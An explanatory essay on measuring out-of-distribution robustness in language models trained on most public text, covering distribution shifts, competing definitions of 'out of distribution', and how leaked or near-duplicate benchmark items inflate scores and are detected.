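# Testing the out-of-distribution robustness of language models trained on most public text

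## How language models are trained and tested

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text comes next. Its out-of-distribution robustness is how accurate it stays on data unlike some reference data, usually the data it learned from. Researchers measure this by comparing scores on test sets, collections of questions or sentences with known right answers. For decades this was fairly routine, because whoever ran the test usually also had the training data and could check that it did not overlap with the test set. Developers now train language models on most public text, which includes the test sets.

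### Training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. Developers start with a neural network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. They train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) all the way through a vast corpus. For a text made of tokens u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, the procedure adjusts the parameters Θ to raise the sum, over every position i, of

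log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ),

where k is the number of earlier tokens in view. The text supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label anything, and the corpus can grow as far as the supply of text allows.

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which publishes training data along with its models, trained four of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on a single corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports training the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. One model in the Qwen3 family was trained on 36 trillion, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). That model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training corpus supposedly contains no text, is unknown but probably falls in 2024.

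About 10 trillion of the tokens used to train *K2-Horizon* are synthetic text that never appeared on any website, and other language models wrote most of them. They include step-by-step reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems and 259 million invented programming tasks. Worked problems like these make up nearly 17 per cent of the corpus, so training includes exam-style questions from the first stage.

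The K2 Team then continues next-token prediction on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, a phase it calls mid-training. The data now include instructions, conversations and records of models carrying out tasks. A base model, meaning a model after pretraining and before post-training, may therefore have trained on more than raw text, though people often assume otherwise. The K2 Team warns that its intermediate models have an advantage over other developers' base models because they have already trained on instructions.

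Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests with good answers. In preference tuning, people or a stronger model judge which answers are better, and developers train the model to favour those answers. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, developers may reward right answers and penalise wrong ones. DeepSeek combines several of these methods. It trains a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It then trains one model to imitate the expert models.

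A user with a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, then has two options. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a few thousand labelled reviews, which changes its parameters. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user writes an instruction, adds three or four labelled reviews and the review to be sorted, and lets the model continue the text. A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot. Few-shot prompting needs no further training and only a few labelled examples, but the wording of the prompt can alter the answer, as van Duijn and colleagues note, so a score reflects both the model and the prompt. The K2 Team uses the same evaluation software for every model it compares for a similar reason.

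### Scores and the held-out test

For film reviews the natural score is accuracy, the share of reviews that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy does not suit tasks where a system has to find things and may return any number of them. Suppose a review names ten actors, and a program lists eight names, six of them right. Its precision, the share of its outputs that are right, is 6/8 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of the right answers that it found, is 6/10 = 0.60. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

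F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If a program lists only one of the ten correct actors and nothing else, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.1. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, while F1 is 0.18.

Any of these numbers describes the particular items in the test. People want to know about items that are not in it, and the step from one to the other has a well-understood logic. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set it out in terms of two quantities. The empirical error of a model f is its average error over the n test items:

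R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its correct label and ℓ a measure of how wrong the model's output is. The expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], is the average error over all the data that the same source could ever produce. Call that source the distribution P. The first quantity is a good estimate of the second if three conditions hold: the test items are independent of the model, so that in particular nobody trained on them; they are independent draws from P; and there are enough of them.

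Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of test items needed to estimate a model's accuracy to a given precision. The chance that the error rate measured on n items differs from the true error rate by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 items, the estimate is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many items.

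The classical way to train and test a model is to collect labelled data from one source, split them at random, train on one part and test on the other. The American defence research agency DARPA made a version of this standard practice in the late 1980s, after years in which it had no good way to check the promises of artificial intelligence researchers. It published data for building systems and scored the systems on data their builders had not seen. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule for comparing models, developed from this practice.

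In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt recalls that statisticians wanted test sets locked in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. This weakens the guarantee even if no one trains on the test items. Hardt and Benjamin Recht explain why in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). A researcher who tries many models on one test set and keeps the best has used the test set to choose the model. The model and the test set are then no longer independent, so the model's error will look too low. Popular test sets go through tens of thousands of such evaluations.

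### Three kinds of shift

A held-out test supports claims only about P, the distribution its data came from. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the claim that a score carries over to other sources as a separate inference that needs its own evidence. A distribution shift occurs when different processes produce the training and test data, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) writes as P_train ≠ P_test.

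The inequality covers several different situations. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on newspaper film reviews labels each text x with a sentiment y, positive or negative. P is then a joint distribution over texts and labels, and it factors in two ways. P(x)·P(y | x) is the mix of texts times the rule linking text to label, while P(y)·P(x | y) is the frequency of each label times the distribution of texts with that label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds of shift according to which of these factors changes.

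In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule for labeling them stays the same. For example, someone might apply the newspaper classifier to posts on a film forum, which are shorter and full of slang. A given sentence expresses the same opinion in both places, but accuracy can still fall because the classifier may have learned something other than the rule. In "I like this movie", an example from Yang and colleagues, the word that should matter is "like". If "movie" appeared more often in positive newspaper reviews, the classifier may also rely on that word, which no longer helps on a forum where everyone uses it often.

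Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the kind of text found under each label stays the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) expresses this as a change in P(y), the distribution of labels, with P(x | y), the distribution of text given the label, preserved. Suppose a classifier is right on 95 per cent of positive reviews and 80 per cent of negative ones. Its accuracy is 87.5 per cent on a test set split evenly between the two. On reviews of a bad year's films, only a fifth of them positive, its accuracy falls to 83 per cent, even though it handles each kind of review as well as before. F1 for the positive class falls much further, from 0.88 to 0.69, because negative reviews now make up nearly half of those the classifier labels positive.

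In the remaining case, concept shift, the texts stay the same but the rule for labeling them changes. For example, a review site might start counting three stars out of five as negative instead of positive. A classifier that had learned the old rule perfectly would then mislabel three-star reviews. It would be odd to call this a lack of robustness, since the classifier could not have inferred the new rule from the text.

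Real changes of source tend to mix all three. Moving from film reviews to car reviews changes the vocabulary, probably changes the share of complaints, and reverses the meaning of some words ("unpredictable" is praise for a plot but a complaint about steering). A lower score on the car reviews could be due to any of these changes. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, and that it is hard for one model to cope with even all reasonable shifts at once. No model is robust to shift in general, so a robustness claim has to specify which shift it covers.

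### Testing robustness before and after web-scale training

Before large language models, researchers could easily identify the distribution shift they were testing. They fine-tuned a fairly small pretrained model on one labelled dataset, then tested it on held-out items from that dataset and on a dataset for the same task from a different source. They might train the sentiment classifier on 20,000 film reviews, for example, then test it on 2,000 more film reviews and 2,000 product reviews. The gap between the two scores measured how much the shift reduced performance. Researchers also combined such pairs into larger suites, such as GLUE-X. Yang and colleagues report an average GLUE-X score of 74.6 per cent for the best model and 80.1 per cent for people, although more than 20 models had already beaten the human baseline on GLUE, which uses conventional held-out tests.

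This worked because the labelled training set was small and its owner knew what was in it. Researchers could make sure that the test items were unseen, by searching 20,000 reviews for them if necessary. They also knew the reference distribution against which "out of distribution" was measured, such as film reviews from particular newspapers and years. The arrangement was never perfect, since the modest models had also had some pretraining, and Yu and colleagues list the leakage of test data through pretraining among the field's unsolved problems. But the models learned the task from the fine-tuning set, so treating that set as the reference was a fair approximation.

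Training on most public text removes both conditions. The K2 Team explains that benchmark items can enter a corpus of trillions of tokens when a web page reproduces them, when a model uses them as raw material for synthetic exercises, or when a public dataset still includes its test portion. This is usually called contamination, and outsiders cannot check for it in the training data of most commercial models. Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, compares the result to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed better, and proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before the test so that all are equally prepared. This is a sensible way to rank models, but it does not show how a model would do on a task for which it had no preparation.

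With few-shot prompting, there may also be no labelled training set to serve as the reference distribution, P_train, only the handful of examples in the prompt. The remaining candidate is the whole training corpus. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that the line between data inside and outside a model's domain blurs as that corpus approaches the size of the internet, especially because commercial developers often don't disclose their sources.

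Publishing a training corpus does not guarantee that a test measures out-of-distribution robustness. The benchmark IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, such as a word limit or a required keyword. For pretraining, the K2 Team generated 8.6 million documents in which a model follows such instructions. The team based the types of instruction on IFEval's list but wrote its own templates and took no prompts from any test. Before any post-training, its largest model averaged 92.1 per cent on IFEval, a level the team describes as typical of fully post-trained systems. The team attributes this score to the instruction data in mid-training. A strict search for copied test items could find nothing in this corpus, but IFEval would still be a poor guide to how the model handles a kind of instruction it had never trained on.

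## What "out of distribution" can mean for a model trained on the web

A test item is out of distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than a stated reference distribution, so the label has no meaning until someone states the reference. For a classifier trained on 20,000 film reviews, nobody needed to state it because the reviews were the obvious choice. For a model trained on the web, there are several possible references, and the same test item can be OOD relative to one but not another.

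Yang and colleagues think researchers urgently need to redefine "out of distribution" for large models, because the pretraining corpus is secret and they therefore cannot show that an example lies outside it. Access to the corpus would help, but researchers would still have to decide which data to compare the test with and how different the two must be.

### Four reference distributions

Suppose someone wants a model to sort posts on a film forum into positive and negative. The prompt contains four labelled newspaper reviews, and the developer's published accuracy comes from a benchmark of newspaper reviews. A slangy, two-line forum post is in distribution relative to the pretraining corpus, since a corpus scraped from the web contains millions of such posts. It may be OOD relative to the post-training data, if those consist mainly of polite requests, mathematics and code. It is OOD relative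 to both the examples in the prompt and the benchmark, because the newspaper reviews are longer and more formal.

The right reference for comparison depends on the question. Users need the benchmark to test whether the published accuracy will hold on the forum, and the prompt to test whether the model copies the style of its examples. They need the post-training data to test whether behaviors learned at that stage, such as keeping to a word limit, extend to new kinds of request. Only the pretraining corpus is relevant to whether the model can handle material unlike anything it was trained on.

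A text that is absent from a model's later training data may still have been in its pretraining data. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) reports tests of GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of open models, after further training on five books. The test texts include *Moby Dick* and *Sense and Sensibility*, which were not among the five. The paper notes that the novels' "exposure during pretraining is unknown", but both have been free online for decades.

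The most thorough attempt to sort such cases is a taxonomy, often called GenBench, by Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022). They classified 619 experiments from 449 papers, and the journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers more than 700 experiments. The taxonomy classifies each experiment on five axes: why the researchers ran it, what kind of generalisation they tested (such as to new domains, languages or tasks), how the data shifted, where the shift came from, and which stages of training and testing the shift fell between.

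The last axis, which Hupkes and colleagues call the locus, corresponds to the choice of reference. A shift can fall between pretraining and test data, between fine-tuning and test data, between pretraining and fine-tuning data, or, for a model with no pretraining, between training and test data. An experiment can also involve several of these shifts. The scheme does not cover two of the references for the film forum. One is the examples in the prompt, which do not count as a distribution because Hupkes and colleagues treat a prompted model as one with an empty training set. The other is the original benchmark, because that comparison is between two test sets.

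Their axis for the kind of shift records whether P(x), P(y | x) or both have changed. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for concept shift, a change in the labelling rule, while *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a change in how common each label is. Hupkes and colleagues also have a category called "assumed shift", for shifts that researchers assume without checking. Their example is BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, some of which are meant to measure generalisation, although the models' training data are not public. By that standard, nearly every claim that a test is OOD for a commercial model's pretraining corpus rests on an assumed shift.

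### Background and semantic shift

It also matters which part of the text changes. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, split the representation of an input x into semantic features φₛ(x), which carry information about the label y, and background features φ_b(x), which do not:

p(φ_b(x) | y) = p(φ_b(x)), but p(φₛ(x) | y) ≠ p(φₛ(x)).

In a background shift, such as moving from film reviews to book reviews, "movie" changes to "book", but "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise. A semantic shift introduces classes that were not in the training data, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

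Background shift and semantic shift are hard to separate in practice. Arora and colleagues classify random spelling errors as background shift. Li and colleagues point out that a misspelling can turn an informative word such as "wonderful" into one that was not in the model's training data, and they count that as semantic shift. Both classifications are defensible, since the kind of shift depends on which word is misspelled.

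Arora and colleagues exclude changes of task, arguing that users usually know what a system is for. This was reasonable for a classifier with one task. But people bring all kinds of requests to a chat model, so a definition of "out of distribution" for chat models has to include new tasks. An unseen class is also harder to define, because a user can describe the new class in the prompt.

### Six criteria and four cases

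After choosing a reference, researchers still need a rule for deciding whether an item is OOD. They use at least six such rules, often without saying which. Below, the reference is the pretraining corpus.

**Low probability.** An item is OOD if the distribution behind the corpus would rarely produce it. Nobody knows that distribution, so researchers estimate it with a language model. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the reference data and scored each text x of T tokens by

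s(x) = exp{(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)},

treating low scores as a sign of OOD text. They measured success by the chance that the method ranks a random OOD item as more foreign than a random reference item, where 50 per cent is guessing. With short film reviews as the reference, it picked out reviews of local businesses 98.7 per cent of the time. Yet a sentiment classifier trained on the film reviews was slightly more accurate on the business reviews, at 94.4 per cent against 93.8. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the method separated two datasets almost as well (94.6 per cent), and there accuracy fell by 22.6 points. So how improbable a text looked said little about how much harm the shift did.

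The score can also rank texts in the wrong order. When the test items contained the phrase "and true is true" five times, GPT-2 rated them as more probable than the reference text, because language models readily predict repetition. The success rate was 19.6 per cent, far below chance.

**Distance from the nearest training item.** Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, define the distance between a text x and the set 𝒳 of training texts as

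d(x, 𝒳) = inf M(x, x′) over all x′ in 𝒳,

where M measures how far apart two texts are. They then consider all the models of a given type that make identical predictions on the training texts, and ask how much those models can differ on a text within distance δ. The answer can only grow with δ. This is a good account of why distance should matter: training fixes a model's behaviour on the training texts and leaves it less constrained elsewhere.

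The distance measure M is difficult to choose. Cen and colleagues suggest the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two token sequences differ. But adding one word at the start of a paragraph shifts every later token, so an almost exact copy can be far from the original by this measure. A measure based on meaning would put the two close together.

Out of distribution can mean simply that an item is **unseen**, with its exact text absent from the training corpus. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) use a sense close to this in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*. They could not see ChatGPT's training corpus, so for OOD data they chose product reviews and medical cases from datasets released in 2022, after the reported end of its training data. They suggest calling these datasets "out-of-example", concede that ChatGPT may have trained on similar ones, and base the case for calling them OOD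 on the passage of time. "Out-of-example" is the more accurate term, because a random held-out sample of the training distribution is also out of example but is not OOD.

**Text from after the knowledge cutoff.** According to Yang and colleagues, researchers obtain OOD tests for large models in two ways, by using data from after the cutoff or by using synthetic data. Dates are easy to check, but a later date doesn't show that a text differs in kind from earlier text.

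An input is an **unseen combination** if its parts all occur in the corpus but never together. Researchers have to define the parts, since almost any twenty-word sentence is a new combination of words. For database queries, the parts might be operations such as sorting and counting.

**An unseen task.** The required mapping from input to output is new, whatever the input looks like.

The table applies these criteria to four cases. "Yes" means that the item is OOD by that criterion.

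| Criterion | Yesterday's news report in ordinary English | An old exam question, reworded | A query over a private company database | A program in an invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability | No | No | In part, if table names are odd | Usually, unless it borrows familiar keywords |
| Far from every training item | Depends on the measure | By wording perhaps, by meaning no | Depends on the measure | Usually |
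| Unseen item | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After the cutoff | Yes | Wording yes, problem no | Only if the database is recent | Only if the language is recent |
| Unseen combination | Yes, of names and events | No | Yes, if column names are ordinary words | No, some parts are new too |
| Unseen task | No | No | In part: a familiar job, but private column meanings | Yes, the rules are new |

The unseen-item criterion is the only one that classifies all four cases the same way, so it is almost useless for telling them apart. The reworded exam question counts as unseen even though the corpus may contain the same problem with its solution. The date criterion is misleading for the database, because a company may have set it up in 2009, long before any model's cutoff, and never published any of it.

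A news report written after training can be familiar in one way and new in another. A model can probably summarise it well, since the corpus is full of news reports and summaries. But if the user asks who won yesterday's match and leaves the report out of the prompt, the model lacks the fact. A program in an invented language can also look ordinary. If the language used Python's vocabulary but made "print" delete a file, every token would be probable, but reading the program as Python would give the wrong meaning.

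The sensible criterion therefore depends on which failure one is worried about. For memorised answers, the criterion is whether the corpus contains the same problem in any wording. For missing facts, it is whether the test material is newer than the corpus. For unfamiliar rules, it is whether the task maps inputs to outputs differently from the corpus.

### The argument that nothing is out of distribution

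One could instead conclude that the term no longer applies to these models at all. The argument goes like this:

1. The training corpus covers nearly all public text.
2. Whatever the corpus covers is in distribution.
3. Test items resemble public text, so no test is OOD.

The claim that models are trained on most public text is roughly right for English text that has been on the open web for years. It is less true when developers filter their training data, as most do. More importantly, people also want models to handle text that is not on the web, such as most company databases, medical records and private letters, and text that has not been written yet.

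The step from coverage to "in distribution" is the weakest. A distribution specifies how often things occur, as well as which things occur. Suppose the corpus and the test both contain several kinds of text, and the model's error rate on kind k is rₖ. If kind k makes up a share pₖ of the corpus and qₖ of the test, the overall error rates are

R_corpus = Σ pₖ rₖ and R_test = Σ qₖ rₖ.

Suppose one kind of example makes up a ten-millionth of the corpus and half of the test. If a model gets every such example wrong instead of right, its error rate rises by 0.0000001 on the corpus and by 0.5 on the test. Training lowers the average error on the corpus, so it does very little to correct this failure, even though the corpus covers the material.

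A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that a ten-millionth of a 22-trillion-token corpus is still 2.2 million tokens, as much text as a shelf of novels, and that this may be plenty to learn from. Testing is needed to determine whether it is enough.

The web is full of misspellings, so models trained on it must have seen a great many, but typos can still lower their accuracy. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) put single-character typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With typos in 5 per cent of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1 to 74.9 per cent, and GPT-5-thinking-nano, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 91.3 to 86.5 per cent. These are no longer leading models.

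GPT-4o mini lost 7 points at a typo rate of 5 per cent and only another 6 when the rate rose to 75 per cent. It is strange that the first few typos did more damage than all the rest, so something else about the altered questions may have contributed to the drop. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that coverage guarantees robustness.

The claim about resemblance concerns only inputs, and a familiar input can require an unfamiliar output. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. A web corpus contains both uses, so a model can learn to use context to tell them apart. But it can't learn from public text that a particular private database marks cancelled orders with a 3 in the "status" column. The question "How many orders did we cancel in March?" is ordinary, but the model needs that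 information to write the correct query.

The best defence of the argument is that the prompt can supply the missing rule. Hupkes and colleagues observe that adding an indicator of the domain or task can turn a change in the rule into a change in the inputs alone. If the user pastes in the database's documentation, the task becomes reading the documentation and writing the query, and the web contains many examples of people doing that. The same applies to the invented language, whose manual also fits in a prompt. On this view, the skill is in distribution even when the item and the rule are both new.

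This may well be how large models handle much of what is new to them, but it changes what "in distribution" means. In the classical set-up, researchers could expect the score on an in-distribution test to be close to an earlier measurement, because the test items came from the same source as the data behind that measurement. Knowing that a task draws on skills found somewhere in the corpus gives them no such basis for predicting the score. A model may follow a familiar manual well and an unfamiliar one badly, and researchers have to test it to find out, so the reply only restates the question of generalisation.

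Cen and colleagues argue the opposite, that real inputs are "inherently out-of-support", because a model almost never meets the exact contexts it saw in training. The two positions can both be true because they use different criteria. Under one, the training data must contain the exact text, while under the other it need only contain text of the same general kind. But if every test is OOD, or none is, the term doesn't distinguish one test from another. It is useful only with a reference and a criterion, and even then it is often a matter of degree.

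### How researchers used the term in 2026

*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on separate parts of the Pile, a large public corpus. One part is a general web crawl. The paper measured out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation by accuracy on existing benchmarks, including ARC and SciQ, two sets of science questions. These benchmarks are OOD in the sense that P_train ≠ P_test, since a set of exam questions is not a random sample of web pages. But a web crawl can also contain science questions with their answers, so readers learn little from the OOD label about how far the benchmarks are from the training text.

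Cen and colleagues train models on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, and count WebText as OOD. WebText is OOD relative to WikiText-2, but one of the models they use is GPT-2, which OpenAI originally trained on WebText. If they started from OpenAI's weights rather than random ones, the "OOD" text is a held-out sample of the model's own pretraining distribution.

Lu and Liu (2026) give a clearer reference distribution in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*. They trained all their models from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web corpus, so all the training data is known. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. Their largest model scored 6.8 on held-out FineWeb-Edu and averaged 10.1 over eleven OOD corpora. These range from C4, another collection of web pages, to program code, court judgments and questions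 in several languages, so the average combines very small shifts with large ones.

Other researchers run the same kind of test under a different name. *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) reports perplexities for models trained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and tested on news, Wikipedia and scientific papers. It calls the results "zero-shot", so a reader who searched for work on OOD robustness would miss it.

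*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement definition for models that take both images and text. It argues that open-ended training makes the boundary of the distribution "ill-defined", so looking for categories absent from training no longer makes sense. Instead, it counts an object as OOD if a model is likely to have learned it poorly in training, because the object is marginal to the scene or has an unusual form. To find such objects, Lin and colleagues use several existing models that match pictures with descriptions, and look for objects that those models connect only weakly with the image. This procedure can be used when the training corpus is hidden. However, it defines OOD partly by the weaknesses of existing models, so poor results on the benchmark are less surprising than they would be on a test chosen without consulting any model.

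Suresh and colleagues also say that true OOD data are hard to define for models with massive pretraining, so they trained a small model on data they knew. They used a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain practically no spelling mistakes, so any misspelled word was OOD relative to all the model's training data, and the researchers could increase the shift gradually by misspelling more words. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was divided into tokens.

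They examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activity as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. When every word contained a typo, almost 30 per cent more features were active than for clean text, and the increase was nearly proportional to the share of misspelled words. Llama 3.1 8B also showed more active features as typos increased, which suggests the finding is not limited to tiny models. But Llama's training data contained many typos, so text with these misspellings was at most rarer than usual for it. Only the small model was clearly tested on text unlike anything in its training corpus.

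## Leaked and near-duplicate test items

With the models most people use, researchers have to work out afterwards which test items were in the training corpus and how much those items raised the score.

### Four ways to train for a test

One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. Training can prepare a model for this exercise in four ways.

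The corpus may contain the exercise itself, word for word, perhaps with the benchmark's own solution. This is a verbatim leak.

The training data may instead contain a semantic duplicate, an item that poses the same problem in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reports one for this exercise. The duplicate uses different names, and its function calls itself on each inner list, whereas the benchmark's solution keeps a stack of lists still to process. Anyone who learned to solve one could solve the other, though the two share almost no text.

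A model may also have been trained on thousands of short Python exercises, none equivalent to the test item. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task". The K2 Team's 8.6 million instruction-following documents are an example, since they cover IFEval's types of instruction but none of its prompts.

Developers can tune a model to one benchmark without using its items, by copying its answer format, generating look-alike examples or guessing what its grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" only when a benchmark's own items enter training. Unlike practice on a kind of task, which should help with any test of that task, benchmaxxing helps mainly with one test.

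Only verbatim leaks and semantic duplicates count as contamination. The boundaries are blurry in practice, because a developer who generates a million Python exercises will produce some semantic duplicates of MBPP by accident.

### How much recall adds to a score

Suppose a model recalls a share c of the test items from training. If m is its accuracy on those items and g its accuracy on items it has not seen, its score is

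S = c·m + (1 − c)·g.

Suppose a model has seen 30 per cent of the test items (c = 0.3) and answers 95 per cent of those correctly (m = 0.95), but only 60 per cent of the rest (g = 0.6). Its score is 0.285 + 0.42 = 0.705, of which recall has added c(m − g), or 10.5 percentage points. A model that had seen none of the items and answered 70.5 per cent of them correctly would get the same score, so separating recall from ability requires estimating c and m by other means.

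The formula also assumes that the recalled items would be as hard as the rest without recall, which is often false. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, are more likely to have duplicates in training data. A model would score above g on those problems even without recall, so c(m − g) overstates how much recall added.

The value of m isn't always close to 1 either, because a model can train on an answer many times and still usually fail to give it. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect of exposure on 2,048 newly invented programming tasks. Each task has four options, and the right one depends on a private fact that a model can't work out from the task. Singh trained two add-on sets of parameters for the same model, each on the private facts for a different half of the tasks, so every task had an exposed and an unexposed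 result. Unexposed accuracy was about 25 per cent, the same as guessing. Exposure raised it by only 3.2 to 10.7 points, even though the training data repeated each fact 32 times in each of two formats. Singh ran the add-ons at well under half strength, so the size of the gain partly reflects that setting.

### Methods of detection

The most direct way to find leaked test items is to search the training corpus for copied text. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for shared 13-grams, which are runs of 13 consecutive words. The question "A baker makes 12 loaves an hour and sells each one for 3 dollars" has 14 words and therefore two 13-grams, and a program searches the corpus for both. If someone has changed "loaves" to "rolls", neither run matches. The search also misses translations. It can raise false alarms too, for example when the corpus contains a news article quoted in a reading test but not the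 test's questions. According to Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, OpenAI flagged more than 90 per cent of the examples in some benchmarks. That figure measures how many examples share text with the corpus, so it can't be used to tell how many answers leaked.

Testers who lack the training corpus can check the probabilities a model assigns to the test items, much as Arora and colleagues did to find OOD text. The loss on a text is the average of −log p over its tokens, and training on the text lowers it. Testers compare the average loss on the benchmark with that on similar items the model cannot have seen. A much lower loss on the benchmark suggests that the model has seen it, but a text can also have a low loss because it is simple or repetitive. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites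 evidence that such signals may become much less informative for models with very large pretraining corpora. Singh notes that post-training can hide them further.

A third method is to show the model the first half of a test item and compare its continuation with the real second half. An exact match suggests that the model saw the item in training, but the second half can be easy to guess from the first. After "Anna has 5 apples and gives 2 to Ben", many people would guess "How many apples does Anna have left?" without having seen the question.

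Free continuation avoids this problem. Testers give a base model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it has answered. If it produces other items from the same test set, complete and in the original wording, nothing in the prompt can explain them. This method only detects items the model can recite. An item that never appears in the output may still have been in the corpus, and the model may have learned its answer without being able to reproduce the question.

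These methods all depend on the original wording, so they are poor at finding semantic duplicates. To find those, researchers have to compare meanings. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items that combined exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and a judgement of meaning. That makes about five million possible pairs, which is manageable for a small post-training set but not for trillions of tokens of web text. The comparison left out reference answers and scoring criteria, so it would not have caught a training task that gave away an answer without restating the question.

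### Base models that recite their tests

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports results from the free-continuation test on 20 benchmarks and four public base models: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if a single generated item contained the whole question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program did not count.

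By this rule ERNIE reproduced 96.3 per cent of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and 85.4 per cent of OpenBookQA, a set of 500 elementary science questions. After answering HumanEval's problem 66, it wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, with their solutions and the original misspelling "examble". This is strong evidence that ERNIE trained on the test set. MiMo reproduced 73.8 per cent of HumanEval, DeepSeek's model 9.1 per cent and Tencent's 6.7 per cent.

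All four models reproduced between 12 and 15 per cent of WinoGrande, but the researchers do not count this as evidence of a leak. The benchmark consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can often write its partner without having memorised it.

They then recalculated every score with the leaked items marked wrong and the total number of items unchanged, and called the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first of the four models to last. MiMo loses 5.0 points, DeepSeek's model 1.5 and Tencent's 1.3.

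The Anti-Hack score is easy to misread as an estimate of what the model can do without its leaks. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE falls from 98.6 to 14.2. But 85.4 per cent of the items now count as wrong whatever the model answers, so even a perfect model would get only 14.6. ERNIE answered 71 of the 73 remaining questions correctly, or 97 per cent. The same arithmetic gives its accuracy on leaked and other items for each benchmark:

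| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Items leaked (%) | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on leaked items (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 | 100 (six items) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99 | 97 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92 | 86 |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 34.6 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76 | 50 |

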